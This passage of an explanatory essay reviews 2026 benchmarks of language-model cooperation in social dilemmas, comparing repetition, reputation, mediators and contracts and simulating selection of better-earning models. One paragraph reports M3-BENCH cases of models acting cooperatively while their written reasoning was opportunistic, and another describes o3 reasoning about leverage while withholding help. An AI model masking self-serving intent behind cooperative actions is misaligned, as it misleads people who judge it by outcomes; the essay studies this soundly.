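In CoopEval, a benchmark published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Tewolde and colleagues changed the rules of the games. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3 30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one of which reasoned in writing before it answered. They told every model to maximize its own points and gave it the payoffs without a story. All combinations of models played the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Traveler's Dilemma, the trust game and the three-player public goods game. They rescaled the payoffs so that 0 means universal defection and 1 means full cooperation, which avoids the arbitrary zero point that distorts the price of anarchy.

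The first mechanism is repetition. After each round, another follows with probability 0.8, and the players see the last three rounds. The Prisoner's Dilemma in this study has payoffs R = 2, S = 0, T = 3 and P = 1. By the same reasoning as before, a player that defects gains 1 at once but can expect to lose 4 later if its partner then defects for good.

With reputation, players change partners every round and see the new partner's record. In the weaker form, the record covers only the partner's own recent rounds. In the stronger form, it also covers what the partner's earlier partners had done before those rounds, so a player can tell whether a past defection was a punishment.

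A mediator is a program that moves for any player who delegates to it. It could cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player who delegates alone. With the payoffs used here, each player then gets 3 if both delegate, and a player who keeps its own move while the other delegates gets at most 1. Whatever the other player does, delegating is at least as good as defecting.

A contract sets payments between the players that depend on their actions. If a lone defector has to pay the cooperator 2, the defector's payoff falls from 4 to 2, the cooperator's rises from 0 to 2, and cooperation becomes the dominant strategy. The contract requires this payment only when exactly one player defects, unlike the reward exchange described earlier, in which the players always share.

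The models wrote the mediators and contracts themselves. Each proposed one, all of them voted, and then each decided whether to use the winning proposal.

### A guarantee that leaves the outcome open

Tewolde and colleagues prove that every mechanism except the weaker form of reputation can sustain cooperation in a subgame perfect equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, the strategies form a Nash equilibrium from every point in the game onwards, which rules out threats that a player would not want to carry out. As in repeated play, the proof relies on the threat of returning to an equilibrium of the original game if anyone breaks the cooperative plan. Reputation, like repetition, needs a high enough chance of another round.

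With the weaker form of reputation, the guarantee is only an ordinary Nash equilibrium. A player who punishes a defector can look like an unprovoked defector to its next partner, so punishing may not be worthwhile. The guarantee is also only an ordinary Nash equilibrium when players see a limited number of past rounds, as in the experiments.

Although the mechanisms have similar guarantees, the results were very different:

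| Mechanism | Average welfare | Lowest-earning model | Average after selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, stronger form | 0.23 | 0.09 | not calculated |
| Reputation, weaker form | 0.32 | 0.20 | not calculated |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 0.45 | 1.00 |

The theorem guarantees that a cooperative equilibrium exists, but not that players will find it. Universal defection also remains an equilibrium under every mechanism.

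Reputation failed partly because the models often defected in the first round, before anyone had a record. In the public goods game and the Traveler's Dilemma, the models other than Gemini did so 50 to 100 per cent of the time. Models that saw that a partner had defected in the previous round then defected 80 to 100 per cent of the time. A good record didn't help much either, since the models cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no record.

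Extra information may even have reduced cooperation, since agents cooperated less under the stronger form of reputation than under the weaker one. In a separate Prisoner's Dilemma test with reputation, agents shown fewer past rounds also cooperated more. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports a similar pattern for some models with reasoning switched off. In a public goods game, Llama 4 Scout cooperated 100 per cent of the time with no history and about 70 per cent with 80 rounds of history. Llama 3.3 70B almost always cooperated, regardless of history length.

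Mediators and contracts did better because one good proposal is enough for the whole group. For most combinations of game and mechanism, at least one proposal won every player's approval 70 to 90 per cent of the time. GPT-4o and Qwen3 30B often failed to delegate to a sound mediator, which helps explain why contracts did better than mediators.

The ranking changes if we use the worst-off model's score instead of the average. Repetition then comes first with 0.50, followed by contracts with 0.45, though the difference is well within the margin of error. The mediator falls to 0.24, which is what GPT-4o earned. Under contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning earned 1.14, more than it would get from full cooperation, because contracts can move payoffs from one player to another.

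### Selection of the better earners

The last column of the table comes from a simulation by Tewolde and colleagues in which users gradually switch to the models that earn more. All six models start with equal shares. At each step, a model's share changes according to its payoff against the current mix, so if one model earns half a point more than another, its share grows by about 5 per cent relative to the other's. After 1,000 steps, average welfare was close to 1 under repetition, mediators and contracts.

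The simulation used payoffs already recorded, so no model learned from it. Welfare rose because the models that had handled the mechanisms badly lost most of their users. In the public goods game with contracts, for example, Qwen3 30B went from second-best earner to second-worst. Without a mechanism, selection removed the more cooperative models instead, and average welfare fell from 0.07 to 0.02.

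The results are encouraging for designers who can choose the rules, but the simulation included only these six models. A company could build an agent to exploit a mediator or a contract, and the researchers leave such agents to future work.

### Disposition or obedience

The scores of 0.61 and 0.07 for unaided models are not directly comparable. The 0.61 is the share of optimal outcomes in six games, two of which involve no conflict of interest, while the 0.07 is a rescaled payoff in four dilemmas. But the contrast remains if we look only at the Prisoner's Dilemma.

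The choice of models explains little of the difference. Five models appear in both studies, counting Gemini 3 Flash once and ignoring possible differences between versions of Qwen3 30B. In Cobben and colleagues' stories, these five reached mutual cooperation 49 per cent of the time, close to the average for all 15 models. With bare payoffs, their average was 6 per cent, and only GPT-4o still cooperated. Tewolde and colleagues also found that GPT-4o was the exception. The story therefore seems to account for most of the difference. The instruction to maximize one's own points may also have contributed, but neither study varied it separately.

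A model that defects after such an instruction is following it. The score of 0.07 therefore predicts what happens when principals give their agents selfish goals, as the sellers' prompts did in the pricing experiments, but it is weak evidence about what the model would do if it were freer to choose.

The stories leave more room for a model's own tendencies, but they don't isolate concern for the players' total payoff. A model that advises limits on autonomous weapons may be acting out of concern for civilians, who have no payoff in the game. A story about two sellers who could both gain by overcharging their customers would separate these motives, because maximizing the sellers' total would harm the customers. The models in this study were also advising someone else, and they might act differently when choosing for themselves.

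Some evidence suggests lasting differences between models. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that a model's provider explains more of the variation in cooperation than its size, generation or reasoning ability, which suggests that the provider's training is responsible. It puts people's average cooperation rate in one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas at about 37 per cent. At that rate, two people choosing independently would both cooperate about 14 per cent of the time, less often than the models did with a story and more often than they did without one.

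Cooperative actions can also hide other motives. *M3-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) scored the actions, reasoning and messages of 11 models in 24 games, and found cases in which a model acted cooperatively while its written reasoning was opportunistic. Such a model might defect as soon as it would gain by doing so, and a score based only on outcomes would not reveal that risk. Both benchmarks measure how a model responds to a type of prompt, and Claude Opus 4.5's fall from 98 per cent to zero is a reason not to assume that either result holds for a different type.

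### Groups of up to 256 agents

Players can monitor one another less easily in large groups than in groups of two or three. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied groups of 4 to 256. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each described a strategy in words and then turned it into a program. The prompt asked for either a collective attitude, using words such as "altruistic", or a selfish one. The programs then played for 20 rounds, and each received only the number of players who had cooperated in the previous round.

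The prompt strongly affected cooperation. In tests with every possible history of a four-player public goods game, Claude's collective programs cooperated 68 per cent of the time and its selfish ones 8 per cent. The same request also produced different results across models, with Gemini's collective programs cooperating only 39 per cent of the time.

Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of others who earned more. After 2,000 generations, welfare on a scale from the worst possible total to the best was:

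| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 91% | 15% |

In the collective-risk game, disaster strikes unless at least half the players contribute. Large groups score 23 per cent, no better than the 24 per cent they would score if everyone defected. The worst outcome is to fall one contributor short, because the contributions are then wasted. In the shared-resource game, players harvest a stock that regrows only if enough of them show restraint.

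Part of the reason is that contributors lose more in larger groups. This public goods game doubles each contribution of 1 and splits the result equally among the group. A contributor gets back 0.5 in a group of 4 but only about 0.03 in a group of 64, and so loses nearly twice as much, although the contribution still adds 1 to the group's total. Small groups are also more likely to consist entirely of cooperators, who then earn enough for others to copy them. If half the population is cooperative, about one in 16 groups of 4 will be all cooperators, but practically no groups of 64 will be.

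These games were also repeated, but selection led to the opposite of what Tewolde and colleagues found under repetition. A player in a group of 64 doesn't know who defected and can't retaliate against one defector without hurting everyone else. The simulation leaves out communication and contracts, so its result is best treated as a warning about large anonymous groups that have neither. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) cites another study in which 35 open models made decisions far from the group optimum in a collective-risk game.

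### Whether stronger reasoning lowers cooperation

Tewolde and colleagues cite two 2025 papers, by Li and Shirado and by Guzman Piedrahita and others, which found that reasoning models cooperate less and free-ride more often. In their own experiments, however, Qwen3 30B and Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning defected just as the reasoning models did when there was no mechanism. The two versions of Gemini are the closest thing to a controlled comparison, and they earned similar amounts under repetition (0.63 with reasoning and 0.65 without) and with a mediator (0.87 and 0.85).

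A model can also cooperate because it doesn't recognise the game. When Cobben and colleagues asked models which of the six games a story represented, Llama 3.2 3B identified only 11 per cent correctly, worse than guessing. Yet it reached mutual cooperation in 77 per cent of the Prisoner's Dilemma stories. Gemini 3 Flash identified 97 per cent of the games and reached mutual cooperation in 18 per cent of the Prisoner's Dilemma stories. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified 91 per cent and cooperated in 75 per cent, so a model that recognises the dilemma doesn't always defect.

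Capable models sometimes withhold help even when they would lose nothing by giving it. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) analysed agents' private reasoning in such a setting and found that OpenAI's o3 often wrote about "leverage" and its bargaining position. GPT-4.1-mini showed almost no sign of deliberate defection but still did poorly because it made mistakes. Low total welfare can therefore come from selfishness or incompetence, which need different remedies.

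Reasoning can make models more likely to cooperate when cooperation is in their own interest. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) tested Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2 in a harmony game, where cooperating is best for a player whatever the partner does. These reasoning models always cooperated, while models without reasoning did not, although the study ran each model only once per condition. In the study's main game, the reasoning models also gave more weight to how their partner had played. This fits the results with mediators and contracts, where models mostly gave their own gain as the reason for cooperating. A model that reasons well about its own payoff will tend to defect in an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma and cooperate once the rules make cooperation the better choice for it.
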